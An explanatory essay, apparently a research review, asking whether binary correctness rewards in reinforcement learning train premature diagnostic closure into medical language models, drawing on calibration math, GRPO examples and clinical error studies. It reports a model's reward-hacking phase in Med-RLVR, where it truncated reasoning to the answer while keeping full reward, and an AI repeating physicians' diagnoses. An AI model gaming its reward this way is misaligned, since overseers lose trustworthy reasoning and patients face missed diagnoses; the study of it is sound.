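# Do outcome-based rewards train premature closure into clinical reasoning models?

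## What are premature closure and outcome-based reward?

Premature closure is the error of accepting a diagnosis before the available evidence justifies dropping the alternatives or ending the search. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) counts it among the most frequently cited cognitive errors in clinical medicine and also reports it in large language models, the text-generating programs behind medical chatbots. Outcome-based reward is a way of training such models that scores only the final answer and ignores everything that led up to it, including the reasoning and any confidence the model states. Many models built to reason about medical cases are trained this way. A model that gets no reward for raising a second possibility or expressing doubt may stop doing either.

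### One patient, three diagnoses

Suppose a patient comes to an emergency department with chest pain. After the history and a first examination, three conditions could explain the findings: A (55% probability), B (30%) and C (15%). This list, with its probabilities, is the differential diagnosis, or differential. C is the most dangerous, and a patient with C who goes home with treatment for A may die. Real cases don't come with such exact probabilities, but using them here makes the definitions easy to check.

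A doctor who names A as the leading diagnosis has made no mistake, since A is the best single guess. Premature closure means treating A as settled, and so ruling out C or cancelling the test that would find it, before the evidence justifies doing so. If a blood test comes back positive in 90% of patients with C and in 5% of patients with A or B, a negative result leaves C with a probability of (0.15 × 0.10) / (0.15 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.95), or about 1.8%, and the doctor might then reasonably stop considering it. A positive result raises the probability to about 76%, so ruling out C before the test is premature. The error is in the procedure, so it is still an error in the 85% of such patients who turn out not to have C. A reward based only on the final answer doesn't penalize this error when the diagnosis is correct, because a doctor who skips the test and one who waits for the result get the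 same score whenever both answer A.

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. If about 55 of a hundred patients like this one have A, a calibrated model that answers A states 55% confidence each time. A model that states 90% on the same patients is overconfident by 35 points.

Expected calibration error (ECE) turns such gaps into one number. It sorts answers into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, use ten groups and write it as

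ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / L) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

where Bₘ is the set of answers in group m and L is the number of answers in all. Take 200 answers. The model gives 100 of them with 90% confidence and gets 55 right; it gives the other 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.175. Zero would be perfect.

The Brier score for an answer is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. If 55% of similar patients have A and the model assigns A 90% confidence, it scores 0.01 when the patient has A and 0.81 when the patient does not, for an average of 0.55 × 0.01 + 0.45 × 0.81 = 0.37. If it assigns 55%, the average is 0.25, the lowest that any stated confidence can achieve. Statisticians call a score a proper scoring rule if stating the true probability gives the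 best average.

In this basic form, both measures cover only the answer the model gives. A model could state 55% for A on all of these patients, reach an ECE of zero, and never mention C. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confidence, the probability that one specific answer is correct, from uncertainty, the spread of belief over all the possible answers. A model should have the same confidence in A for a patient at 55/30/15 as for one at 55/45/0, but the two patients need different tests.

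### Training on the final answer

A medical reasoning model starts as a base model, a network that has learned from a large amount of text to predict the next word. Developers often continue with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples, each with a question, a written-out chain of reasoning and a correct answer. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of reasoning in medical language models in the journal *eLife*, describes this as the common first step. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. When the score comes from an automatic check against a known answer, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The most common score is the binary correctness reward, which is 1 if the answer matches the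 reference answer and 0 otherwise.

Exam questions suit this method because thousands of them exist and each has an official answer. *Med-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes a typical one. A man of 65 reaches the emergency department half an hour after the onset of acute chest pain, and the candidate must choose which of five drugs to add to aspirin. The official answer is clopidogrel. The *eLife* review's medical example of abductive reasoning, or inference to the most likely explanation, is the step from symptoms to a possible diagnosis. That kind of inference can leave the matter open, but an exam question is written to have one right option, and the candidate cannot order another test.

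Much of this training now uses group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several answers to the same question with one another. In this table's example, the chest-pain patient becomes an exam question with A as the reference answer, and the model writes eight answers. The reasoning is invented, but the arithmetic follows the formula that *Beyond Distillation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives for its model, AlphaMed.

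| Sample | Reasoning | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weighs A, B and C; notes that C needs a test | A | 1 | +0.77 |
| 2 | Weighs A and B | A | 1 | +0.77 |
| 3 | Names A at once | A | 1 | +0.77 |
| 4 | Calls A certain | A | 1 | +0.77 |
| 5 | Dismisses C for a bad reason | A | 1 | +0.77 |
| 6 | Weighs A and B, prefers B | B | 0 | −1.29 |
| 7 | Names B at once | B | 0 | −1.29 |
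| 8 | Weighs all three, picks C as the one not to miss | C | 0 | −1.29 |

The advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The mean is 5/8, or 0.625, and the standard deviation is 0.484, so a correct answer gets 0.375 / 0.484 = +0.77 and a wrong one gets −0.625 / 0.484 = −1.29. The algorithm then raises the probability of every word in samples 1 to 5 and lowers the probability of every word in samples 6 to 8. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can change any word's probability, and training then moves on to the next question.

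Sample 1, which still treats C as possible, gets the same advantage as sample 4, which calls A certain. But one round shows little about where training ends up, because what the model learns depends on how the updates add up over many patients, some with A and some with C. If the reference answer had been C, sample 8 would have received +2.65 and each of the others −0.38.

Because answers are compared only within the group, every advantage is zero when all eight are right or all eight are wrong, and the model learns nothing from the question. Liu and colleagues leave such questions out when they count the "effective" ones in a batch. If the model has stopped producing C altogether, all eight answers are wrong even for a patient whose reference answer is C, so the reward does not push the model back towards C.

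### The early recipes and their successors

HuatuoGPT-o1 was an early medical model of this type. In *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) started with 192,000 multiple-choice exam questions. They removed the easy ones and those with several correct answers, then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to remove any whose answer might be ambiguous. They rewrote the remaining 40,000 as open questions and used half of them for imitation. GPT-4o attempted each question, and whenever a checker rejected its answer, it had to explore a new path, backtrack, verify or correct itself until it reached the reference answer. The smaller model then learned from a version of the whole search that had been rewritten to read smoothly. They used the other half for reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong one and 0 for a response with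 no thinking before the answer.

The worked examples in this recipe show a model abandoning its first answer, which is the opposite of premature closure. But the filter for unique answers tends to remove cases like the chest-pain patient, where two or three diagnoses still fit the evidence. The model therefore gets little practice on cases where it should keep several diagnoses open.

Zhang and colleagues skipped the imitation stage. For Med-RLVR, they trained a small base model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, directly on the 10,178 training questions of MedQA, a collection of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Like Chen and colleagues, they used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a second network to estimate the expected reward, whereas GRPO uses the group's mean. The reward was 1 for the correct option, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for output in the wrong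 format. On health questions from a different exam set, the trained model scored about 8 percentage points higher than a model trained only to imitate the correct answers.

Partway through training in the same experiment, the model began to state its answer at the start of its reasoning and to cut the rest drastically short. Zhang and colleagues call this stage the "Direct Answer Hacker" and treat it as reward hacking, which means raising the reward in a way the designers did not intend. Their examples include the model's responses to the chest-pain question at two points in training. The earlier response goes through all five drugs and rejects four of them. The reasoning in the later one is two sentences long and mentions only clopidogrel. Both responses earn a reward of 1.

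This example is suggestive, but the researchers picked it as an illustration, and they suspect that the multiple-choice format caused the result, since a prompt that lists the options leaves little to search for. The model may also still be able to name the other drugs if asked, even though its explanation is shorter. Zhang and colleagues also tried penalising wrong answers, but this slightly lowered performance and increased the hacking.

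AlphaMed uses the simplest training method of the three. Liu and colleagues started from Llama 3.1, a general instruction-following model, and gave it no medical worked examples. They trained it with GRPO on 19,178 questions from MedQA and MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance questions, sampling eight answers per question. The reward was 1 if the response ended in the correct option and 0 otherwise. The 8-billion-parameter version's accuracy on MedQA rose from 58.7% to 76.2%, a large gain on the measure the reward targets. Liu and colleagues measured only accuracy on all six benchmarks, so their results cannot show what happened to the model's confidence or to the alternatives it considered.

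Later developers still reward the checkable answer but have added other rewards. *Baichuan-M2* (2025) describes a first stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with "definitive and unique answers", followed by a stage with rubrics (lists of criteria that a second model checks one by one) and a stage of conversations with simulated patients. It calls binary checks insufficient for clinical work. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), from the same team, divides a consultation into stages, including questioning, laboratory tests and diagnosis, and rewards them separately. *MamaReason* (2026) follows the older outline, with 10,122 worked examples and then reinforcement learning on 1,000 short cases, but rewards findings, urgency and management as well as diagnosis. *TrustMed-RL* (2026) still rewards the final diagnosis, and gives a reward of −0.05 for a wrong diagnosis made without any work-up.

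*G3PO* (2026) reports that checking outcomes alone is still a strong training signal on medical benchmarks, and AlphaMed, which was trained with a binary outcome reward, did best among the specialised medical models in that paper's comparison. Combining several rewards makes it harder to trace the cause of premature closure. If a model trained on four rewards closes too early, any of them might be responsible, or none, whereas the binary reward is an obvious candidate when a model trained like AlphaMed does so.

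### Four behaviours under one name

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, define premature closure in a language model as "inappropriate commitment under uncertainty". In multiple-choice questions, they remove the correct option and count how often the model picks one of the others, although the instructions allow it to decline to choose. In open conversations, they count confident or specific advice where asking the patient a question, making a referral or refusing would have been safer. These are sensible measures of commitment, but neither would detect a model that has lost diagnosis C. The term "premature closure" can cover at least four behaviours.

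| Behaviour | In the chest-pain patient | A way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Giving one answer only | The output is A and nothing else | Number of diagnoses in one response |
| Losing the alternatives | B and C hardly ever appear, even when the user asks for a list or samples many answers | Coverage: how much of the set of acceptable diagnoses appears in the answers |
| Overstating confidence | The model states 90% for A | ECE or Brier score |
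| Ending the investigation early | The model answers A without ordering the test for C | Share of the available information it requests; abstention when no answer has support |

Hu and colleagues make a similar distinction. They argue that many language model failures are forms of miscalibration, and they use premature closure as an example in an appendix. Semantic miscalibration is high confidence in a wrong diagnosis. Metacognitive miscalibration is failing to recognise that it would be better to ask a clarifying question or abstain. A systematic preference for common diagnoses over other plausible ones may involve distributional miscalibration. They write that the first two failures "need not co-occur", since a model may express low confidence but still answer because its policy favours responsiveness.

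Those three types match overstating confidence, ending the investigation early and losing the alternatives. Giving only one answer has no counterpart in the appendix and arguably needs none, because a single answer may be what the prompt required. The model could still produce B in 30 of 100 samples. The appendix presents an argument but no experiment of its own, and Hu and colleagues describe their framework as diagnostic rather than causal. It gives a good reason to distinguish the behaviours but doesn't establish what causes any of them.

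Experimental evidence also suggests that rewarding a model for confidence that matches its accuracy does not necessarily preserve the differential. Puri and colleagues trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model on DDXPlus, a set of diagnostic cases in which several diagnoses can be acceptable. One version learned from the binary correctness reward, and the other from the same reward minus a Brier penalty, which favours confidence that matches accuracy. Both gave one answer at a time, and the researchers drew several answers per case and scored their diversity, with 1 meaning that all of them differed. The binary version scored 0.62 and the version with the Brier penalty scored 0.50. The experiment used only one dataset and one small model, so the size of the difference remains uncertain.

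In a study by Braitsch and colleagues, stopping early looks common when measured by the information models requested, although premature closure looks rare in their written reasoning. The researchers gave 32 models 20 difficult blood-cancer cases in three rounds, and the models had to request each piece of clinical information before committing to a diagnosis. The models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds and 26% in the last. Not all of the information they left out was necessary, but it included molecular results that matter for choosing a treatment. The researchers also annotated the written reasoning of 17 of the models for cognitive biases and process errors, including premature closure, and found an error of any kind in only 8.8% of the evaluations.

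## How much harm does premature closure do, and does it cause the errors?

How much premature closure researchers find in doctors depends on where they look, as it did in the blood-cancer study of models. Researchers have estimated harm only for diagnostic error as a whole, which covers missed, delayed and wrong diagnoses whatever their cause. Premature closure accounts for some of that harm, but researchers still disagree about whether it causes errors or only accompanies them.

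### The national estimate

In 2015 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded in *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* that "most people will experience at least one diagnostic error in their lifetime". Sarvari and Al-fagih (2025), in *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients*, cite the same report for estimates that diagnostic errors account for about 10% of patient deaths and 6% to 17% of hospital complications. The National Academies gave no national count of errors because they judged the available research inadequate. In *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023) report that published estimates of serious harm in the United States ranged from 40,000 to 4 million people a year, and they set out to produce a firmer number.

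They started with 15 dangerous diseases: five vascular events such as stroke, five infections such as sepsis, and five cancers. For each disease, they took the number of new cases a year from hospital discharge records or cancer registries. They multiplied this number by the share of cases that doctors miss or diagnose late, which came from clinical studies, to estimate the number of errors. To estimate serious harm, they multiplied the same number of cases by the share of all patients who die or are permanently disabled because of such an error. For stroke, about 952,000 cases and an error rate of 17.5% give roughly 166,000 errors, and a serious-harm rate of 9.8% gives roughly 94,000 people seriously harmed.

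Adding the remaining vascular events, infections and cancers brought the total to 603,000 serious harms. Earlier clinical research had attributed 75.8% of all serious harm from misdiagnosis to these three categories, so Newman-Toker and colleagues divided the total by 0.758 and estimated 795,000 serious harms a year, with a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000. They break this down into 371,000 deaths and 424,000 permanent disabilities.

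The harm per error is the least certain number in this calculation. Most studies of missed diagnoses don't record what happened to the patient, so the harm rate for every disease is based on the same five studies. Those studies recorded 1,216 errors and 374 serious harms, a rate of 30.8%. The researchers adjusted that rate up or down for each disease according to how severe malpractice claims for it tend to be.

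*How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?* (Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber, 2023), an editorial in the same journal, examined those five studies one by one. In two of them, physicians recalled an error, and they probably remember the ones that ended badly. Two more began with a search of records for signs that something had gone wrong, which also selects for harm. The fifth relied on voluntary incident reports and probably missed serious events. On balance, this suggests that 30.8% is too high, although nobody can say by how much.

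The editorial's other objection is to which hospital diagnoses were counted. Newman-Toker and colleagues included conditions listed first or second on the discharge record and applied the same harm rate to both. Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues argue that missing a secondary condition usually does less harm. Counting only the first-listed diagnosis lowers the estimate to 549,000, which they think is closer to the truth. Hospital autopsy studies offer some support for the lower figure. They attribute 8.4% of deaths to misdiagnosis (confidence interval 5.2% to 13.1%), whereas the main estimate implies that misdiagnosis accounts for 14.1% of all US deaths, and the lower estimate implies 9.8%. The comparison is loose because Newman-Toker and colleagues expected the rate in hospital to be lower than the rate across all care.

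Half a million is still a very large number, but the editorial says that errors "contributed" to these harms rather than caused them. Some of the patients would have died or become disabled even with a prompt diagnosis, and estimating how many would require a comparison group of similar patients who were diagnosed correctly. The total also leaves out harm from unnecessary tests and from treating conditions that would never have troubled the patient. A doctor who never stopped investigating would cause more of that kind of harm, so we can't tell from the 795,000 figure whether doctors, on balance, stop too early.

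### How much of it involves premature closure

*Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005), a study of one hundred errors, is usually cited for the importance of premature closure. The cases involved internists (specialists in adult internal medicine) and came from hospital quality reviews, voluntary reports, and autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis. Ninety of the cases involved injury, including 33 deaths. The researchers reviewed the records, interviewed the clinicians where they could, and listed everything that had contributed to each error.

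They sorted the contributing factors into three groups. No-fault factors include diseases that present in an unusual way. System-related factors include poor communication, bad procedures and inefficient processes. Cognitive factors are the clinician's faulty knowledge, faulty data gathering or faulty synthesis of the data, according to *Diagnostic errors by medical students*. Cognitive factors contributed to 74% of the errors and system-related factors to 65%. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* reports that 7% of cases had only no-fault factors, 19% only system-related factors and 28% only cognitive factors, which leaves 46% with both system-related and cognitive factors.

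Most of the cognitive problems involved synthesis. Premature closure was the single most common cause, and inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

Papers on medical AI often quote these findings alongside the national estimate. Sarvari and Al-fagih cite 800,000 deaths and disabilities a year, then report that 75% of diagnostic errors are cognitive and that premature closure is among the most common causes. They don't multiply the figures, and the product (74% of 795,000 is about 588,000) would not be a meaningful estimate of the harm from cognitive errors. Graber and colleagues found 548 factors in 93 cases, or 5.9 per case, so removing one factor might not have prevented the error. Their hundred cases were also ones that had come to light among internists, not a sample of the strokes, infections and cancers behind the national figure.

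Studies that examine only known errors also can't show how often early closure leads to harm, or how much harm would remain without it. Take a hundred patients like the one with chest pain, and suppose a doctor sends all of them home with treatment for A and never orders the test for C. Fifteen of them have C. If those fifteen come to harm and a review panel examines their cases, the panel could reasonably label every one as premature closure. But the test detects 90% of patients with C, so ordering it would still have missed one or two of the fifteen. The panel would also never see the 55 patients who had A, for whom the same shortcut produced the right diagnosis.

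For these reasons, nobody can yet assign a share of the national burden to premature closure. Other studies confirm that something like it is common in diagnostic errors. A 2026 Swiss study, *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, started from hospital admissions instead of known errors. Two clinicians reviewed the records of 347 internal medicine patients and found at least one diagnostic error in 52 (15%). In 40 of the 52, the doctors had failed to consider the correct diagnosis, and in 31 they had failed to order appropriate tests. But a doctor can fail to consider a disease because they dropped it too soon or because they never knew it could present that way, and the patient's record may look the same in both cases.

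### Does closing early cause the error?

Most research has inferred premature closure from wrong diagnoses. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, tried to observe it as it happened. They gave 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates 12 written cases, each based on a real patient with a confirmed diagnosis. Each case had three versions. One was plain, and the other two contained a "salient distracting feature", a prominent detail that points towards a different disease, at either the beginning or the end. Each student read all 12 cases once, four in each version.

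One of the cases describes a 45-year-old lawyer with abdominal pain. His liver has an irregular surface, his chest has small spider-shaped blood vessels, and his testicles have shrunk. These signs all fit cirrhosis, the correct answer. The distracting feature is his prostate cancer surgery five years earlier, and a student who follows it will diagnose a recurrence.

The experiment used time spent on the case to distinguish between two explanations of the distracting feature's effect. Students should spend less time if the feature makes them close early, and more if it sets up a competition between two diagnoses. They read the history, examination and laboratory results on separate screens, and the software recorded the time on each.

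| Version of the case | Mean accuracy | Diagnoses that followed the distraction | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distracting feature | 27% | 13% | 0.490 |
| Feature at the end | 17% | 30% | 0.463 |
| Feature at the beginning | 11% | 33% | 0.436 |

When students saw the feature early, they were less accurate and read faster than on the plain cases. They spent 0.054 seconds less on each word, or about eight seconds less on a 150-word case. Al Essa and colleagues conclude that early bias works through premature closure, not through competition between hypotheses.

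The time difference is good evidence against competition, at least for the early feature, but weaker evidence that position matters. The early and late versions did not differ significantly in accuracy or in the number of distraction errors, and the gap between their reading times, 0.027 seconds a word, is about as large as the standard error on each average. Also, when the feature comes at the end, little text remains to hurry through, so total reading time could hardly fall much even if the students closed prematurely on it.

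Two more features of the design limit what the result means. Students were told to work as fast as possible and that "the first impression is often correct", which Al Essa and colleagues accept may have enlarged the effect. The students also could not order or cancel anything, because every finding appeared on the screen automatically, so the experiment measured how much attention they gave to later information rather than whether they would have stopped looking for it.

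Al Essa and colleagues also reject the common description of premature closure as a bias in its own right. In their view, the distracting feature suggests a wrong diagnosis, and the student closes early because they become confident in it. "The biasing information is the culprit, not premature closure," they write. If the same is true of models, rewarding them for asking more questions might not help much, since a model that is confident in a wrong diagnosis could gather the extra findings and discount them.

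In *The stories the data can tell*, a commentary on the experiment, Geoff Norman of McMaster University (2026) goes further and proposes that the students may have shown no bias at all. The experimenters labelled the cancer operation "distracting", but to a student it is one more fact about the patient, and a fact associated with recurrent cancer ought to make recurrent cancer more probable. A program that applied Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, would also raise that probability. Norman reports that he confirmed this on the cirrhosis case by using AI to model a Bayesian diagnosis.

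Invented numbers can illustrate this argument. Suppose that the complaint alone makes cirrhosis six times as probable as recurrent cancer, and that a past cancer operation is ten times as common in patients with a recurrence as in patients with cirrhosis. The operation then raises the odds of cancer from 1:6 to 10:6, a probability of about 63%. Suppose also that the signs in the liver, blood vessels and testicles are together 20 times as common in cirrhosis. They lower the odds of cancer to 10:120, or about 8%. Two students can both update correctly on what they know and still give different answers. One who knows what those signs mean will answer cirrhosis, while one who doesn't will treat them as uninformative, stay at 63% and answer cancer.

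So the Bayesian account explains the errors only if something else is missing, most likely knowledge. Al Essa and colleagues make a similar point, reporting that in their earlier experiments the effects of bias disappeared when physicians knew enough about the diseases involved, particularly the findings that distinguish similar diseases. The students' scores are consistent with this. They averaged only 27% even on cases without the distracting feature, and most of their wrong answers on those cases had nothing to do with that feature.

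Norman acknowledges a gap in his own account. Bayes' rule gives the same result whatever order the evidence arrives in, so it predicts no difference between an early and a late feature, though he regards the observed difference as small. The rule also doesn't obviously explain why students read faster after an early feature, unless a student who already thinks the answer is clear has good reason to skim. Whether such skimming is rational or premature closure depends on whether the evidence and the student's knowledge justified that confidence, which reading times cannot show.

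Graber and colleagues found that faulty knowledge was uncommon, which is evidence against the claim that missing knowledge drives these errors. Part of the difference must come from the people studied, since practising internists know more than students. Part may come from the method. A reviewer who reads that an internist missed a case of cirrhosis will assume that the internist had heard of cirrhosis, and will look for a fault in the reasoning. The reviewer can't easily discover that this doctor didn't know how much weight to give one physical sign. Definitions add to the confusion. *Framing diagnostic error* describes cognitive errors as mistakes by clinicians who were able to make the correct diagnosis, but then includes inadequate training among their causes. *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, which used the physicians' own explanations, found premature closure among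 the most common categories but cites other research suggesting that poor diagnostic skill may underlie it.

Hindsight makes all of these classifications less reliable. Reviewers usually know how the case ended, and a decision that looked sensible at the time can look careless to someone who knows that the patient had C. According to a case commentary published by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), judging diagnostic errors carries substantial risks of both hindsight bias and outcome bias, which is the habit of judging a decision by its result. Norman adds that tests of whether reviewers agree on which biases are present in a case have not found agreement. He cites a 2017 experiment he worked on with Laura Zwaan, who also co-wrote the student study. A reviewer who detects premature closure only when the diagnosis turns out wrong is in effect judging the reasoning by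 its result, as the binary correctness reward does.

If biases caused most errors, teaching doctors to recognise them should reduce errors, but Norman finds little evidence that it does. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose work inspired much of this research, was also pessimistic about training people out of their biases. Tools that make doctors go back over the case have done somewhat better. In *AI-assisted human clinical reasoning in the ICU*, El Gharib, Jundi and colleagues (2024) cite a 2022 meta-analysis as finding that checklists and structured reflection improve accuracy by a clinically important amount, although they describe the overall impact as limited. This fits the knowledge account fairly well, because a prompt to reconsider helps doctors who failed to use knowledge they had but does little for those who never had it.

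Physicians are also poor judges of their own accuracy, which matters if confidence leads them to close early. In a 2013 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Meyer and colleagues asked 118 physicians to diagnose four written cases, two easier and two harder, and to rate their confidence out of ten. Accuracy dropped from 55.3% on the easier cases to 5.8% on the harder ones, while average confidence dropped only from 7.2 to 6.4. If those ratings are read roughly as percentages, the physicians were overconfident by about 17 points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones. Matching their calibration would therefore be a low standard for a model. The more confident physicians also requested fewer additional tests. This correlation is what one would expect if confidence made them stop investigating sooner, but it does not establish that it did.

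### From the model's answer to the patient

A model that commits to the wrong diagnosis harms a patient only if someone acts on its answer. In hospitals that person is usually a clinician, who could notice the mistake. Several experiments have tested how often clinicians notice such mistakes.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Graders who did not know each physician's group scored the differential, the evidence for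 and against each diagnosis, and the proposed next steps.

Physicians given the accurate advice averaged 84.9%, and those given the flawed advice averaged 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. On the leading diagnosis alone, they scored 90.5% and 76.1%. These averages include three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the raw gap on the three cases with flawed advice was about 23 points on the main score, about twice the overall raw gap.

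*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the planted errors. A woman of 55 had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that grew worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disorder of the connection between nerves and muscles. The altered recommendation gave the diagnosis as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. The physicians had evidence against this diagnosis in the case description. Another warning sign was that the recommendation cited an electrical test of the muscles that nobody had shown them.

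The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), whose study Bihorac also summarises, did make that comparison. They asked 457 clinicians in 13 US states to assess cases of acute respiratory failure. When the clinicians saw predictions from an AI model deliberately given a systematic bias, their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided accuracy. Showing them which areas of the chest X-ray the model had relied on recovered little of the loss.

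Experience offers partial protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The knowledge account would predict the smaller drop among experts, though they still did badly. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong, so the figures come from a strong test of deference, not ordinary practice.

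Showing clinicians a ranked list of diagnoses might protect against this, because they can see that the first is not certain and which others to check. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 published cases with scans. One group had no AI, and the others saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis, a list of five in order of likelihood, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. The last column of the table gives the share of answers that matched the model's first diagnosis when that diagnosis was wrong. Where there are two figures, the first is for correct explanations and the second for incorrect ones.

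| What the radiologists saw | Model's first diagnosis correct | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Matched the model when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25.0%, 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63.3%, 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

Radiologists did worst with the list, giving the model's wrong first diagnosis more than twice as often as those who saw a single answer. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking of diagnoses that aren't on it. That would be a second kind of premature closure, in which the clinician doesn't look beyond the model's differential.

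The formats are hard to compare directly because GPT-4 gave different answers in each. Its first diagnosis was wrong in seven of the 20 cases with the list, five with the single answer and four with the step-by-step reasoning, so the last column compares behaviour on different sets of cases. A radiologist whose answer matched the model's also may not have followed it, since both could have made the same natural mistake. When Spitzer and colleagues restricted the analysis to cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the list group scored 95.8% and the step-by-step group 94.0%. But that restriction drops the cases in which the format could matter most, and a regression that adjusts for whether the output was correct still favoured step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so its error rates are weak evidence about current models.

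Even with these reservations, the result weakens an assumption behind much of the concern about single answers, which is that patients automatically benefit when a model preserves the differential. The list shown to radiologists included the correct diagnosis in 80% of cases, but they did no better, within the margin of error, than radiologists with no AI.

The order of consultation might also matter, because doctors who write down their own diagnosis before seeing the model's have something to compare it with. Bihorac reports a randomised trial by researchers at Stanford and Microsoft in which 70 physicians scored 85% when the AI answered first and 82% when they answered first, a difference that was not statistically significant. In another experiment, 48 physicians listened to heart sounds while an AI model grew steadily less reliable, and recording their own judgement first did not improve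 their overall accuracy. The Stanford and Microsoft trial also found that physicians' diagnoses influenced the AI's. In an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges, the AI's answer repeated all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had been given them, compared with 3% when it had answered first. The model may therefore repeat a wrong diagnosis if a doctor has already settled on it and includes it when asking for a second opinion.

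All of these experiments used written cases, recordings or images, and none of them affected a patient. Evidence from ordinary care is thinner and mixed. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot that supports referrals from primary care to specialists. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't, and the two sets showed no significant difference in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. This suggests that doctors weren't copying the chatbot wholesale, but the researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show what doctors would have done with a wrong assessment. Some evidence on that comes from an older technology, the machines that record the heart's electrical activity and print an automatic interpretation along with the trace. *Black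 Box Warning* cites a study of traces that the machine had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and in 10% the mistake led to unnecessary treatment with rhythm drugs and anticoagulants, which can cause serious bleeding.

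## What does rewarding one correct answer favour?

Clinicians accept a sizeable share of a model's wrong answers, so it matters which answers training makes more probable. When a patient's findings leave several diagnoses open, a model maximises its expected reward under the binary correctness reward by always naming the most likely one. This is a proper reply to a request for a single answer, so it isn't yet premature closure. But the model gets no extra reward for keeping the other diagnoses open, and no reward for withholding an answer when the evidence is limited.

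### The best policy for the chest-pain patient

A model can give different answers each time it reads the same case. Its policy is the set of probabilities with which it gives them, here q(A), q(B) and q(C). Suppose the model meets many patients with the same findings as the chest-pain patient. It can't tell them apart, but 55% have A, 30% have B and 15% have C. To get its expected reward, multiply the chance of giving each answer by the chance that the answer is right, and add the results:

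expected reward = 0.55 × q(A) + 0.30 × q(B) + 0.15 × q(C)

A model that always answers A earns an average reward of 0.55. A model that answers in proportion to the probabilities earns 0.55² + 0.30² + 0.15² = 0.415. No policy earns more than 0.55, because the average reward is a weighted average of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15. Moving one percentage point of probability from C to A adds 0.004, however little probability C has left. *SanSi* (2026), a paper on training a decision model, makes the general point that a reward of 1 or 0 trains the answer and not the probability.

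Training approaches this policy gradually. In REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this family, the average push on an answer is q × (p − mean reward), where q is the chance that the model gives the answer and p is the chance that the answer is right. If the model starts by giving each answer as often as it is right, its mean reward is 0.415, and the pushes are +0.074 for A, −0.035 for B and −0.040 for C. The model learns to give C less often, even though C is right for 15% of patients, because 15% is below the mean. As A becomes more frequent, the mean rises, and B and C fall further below it.

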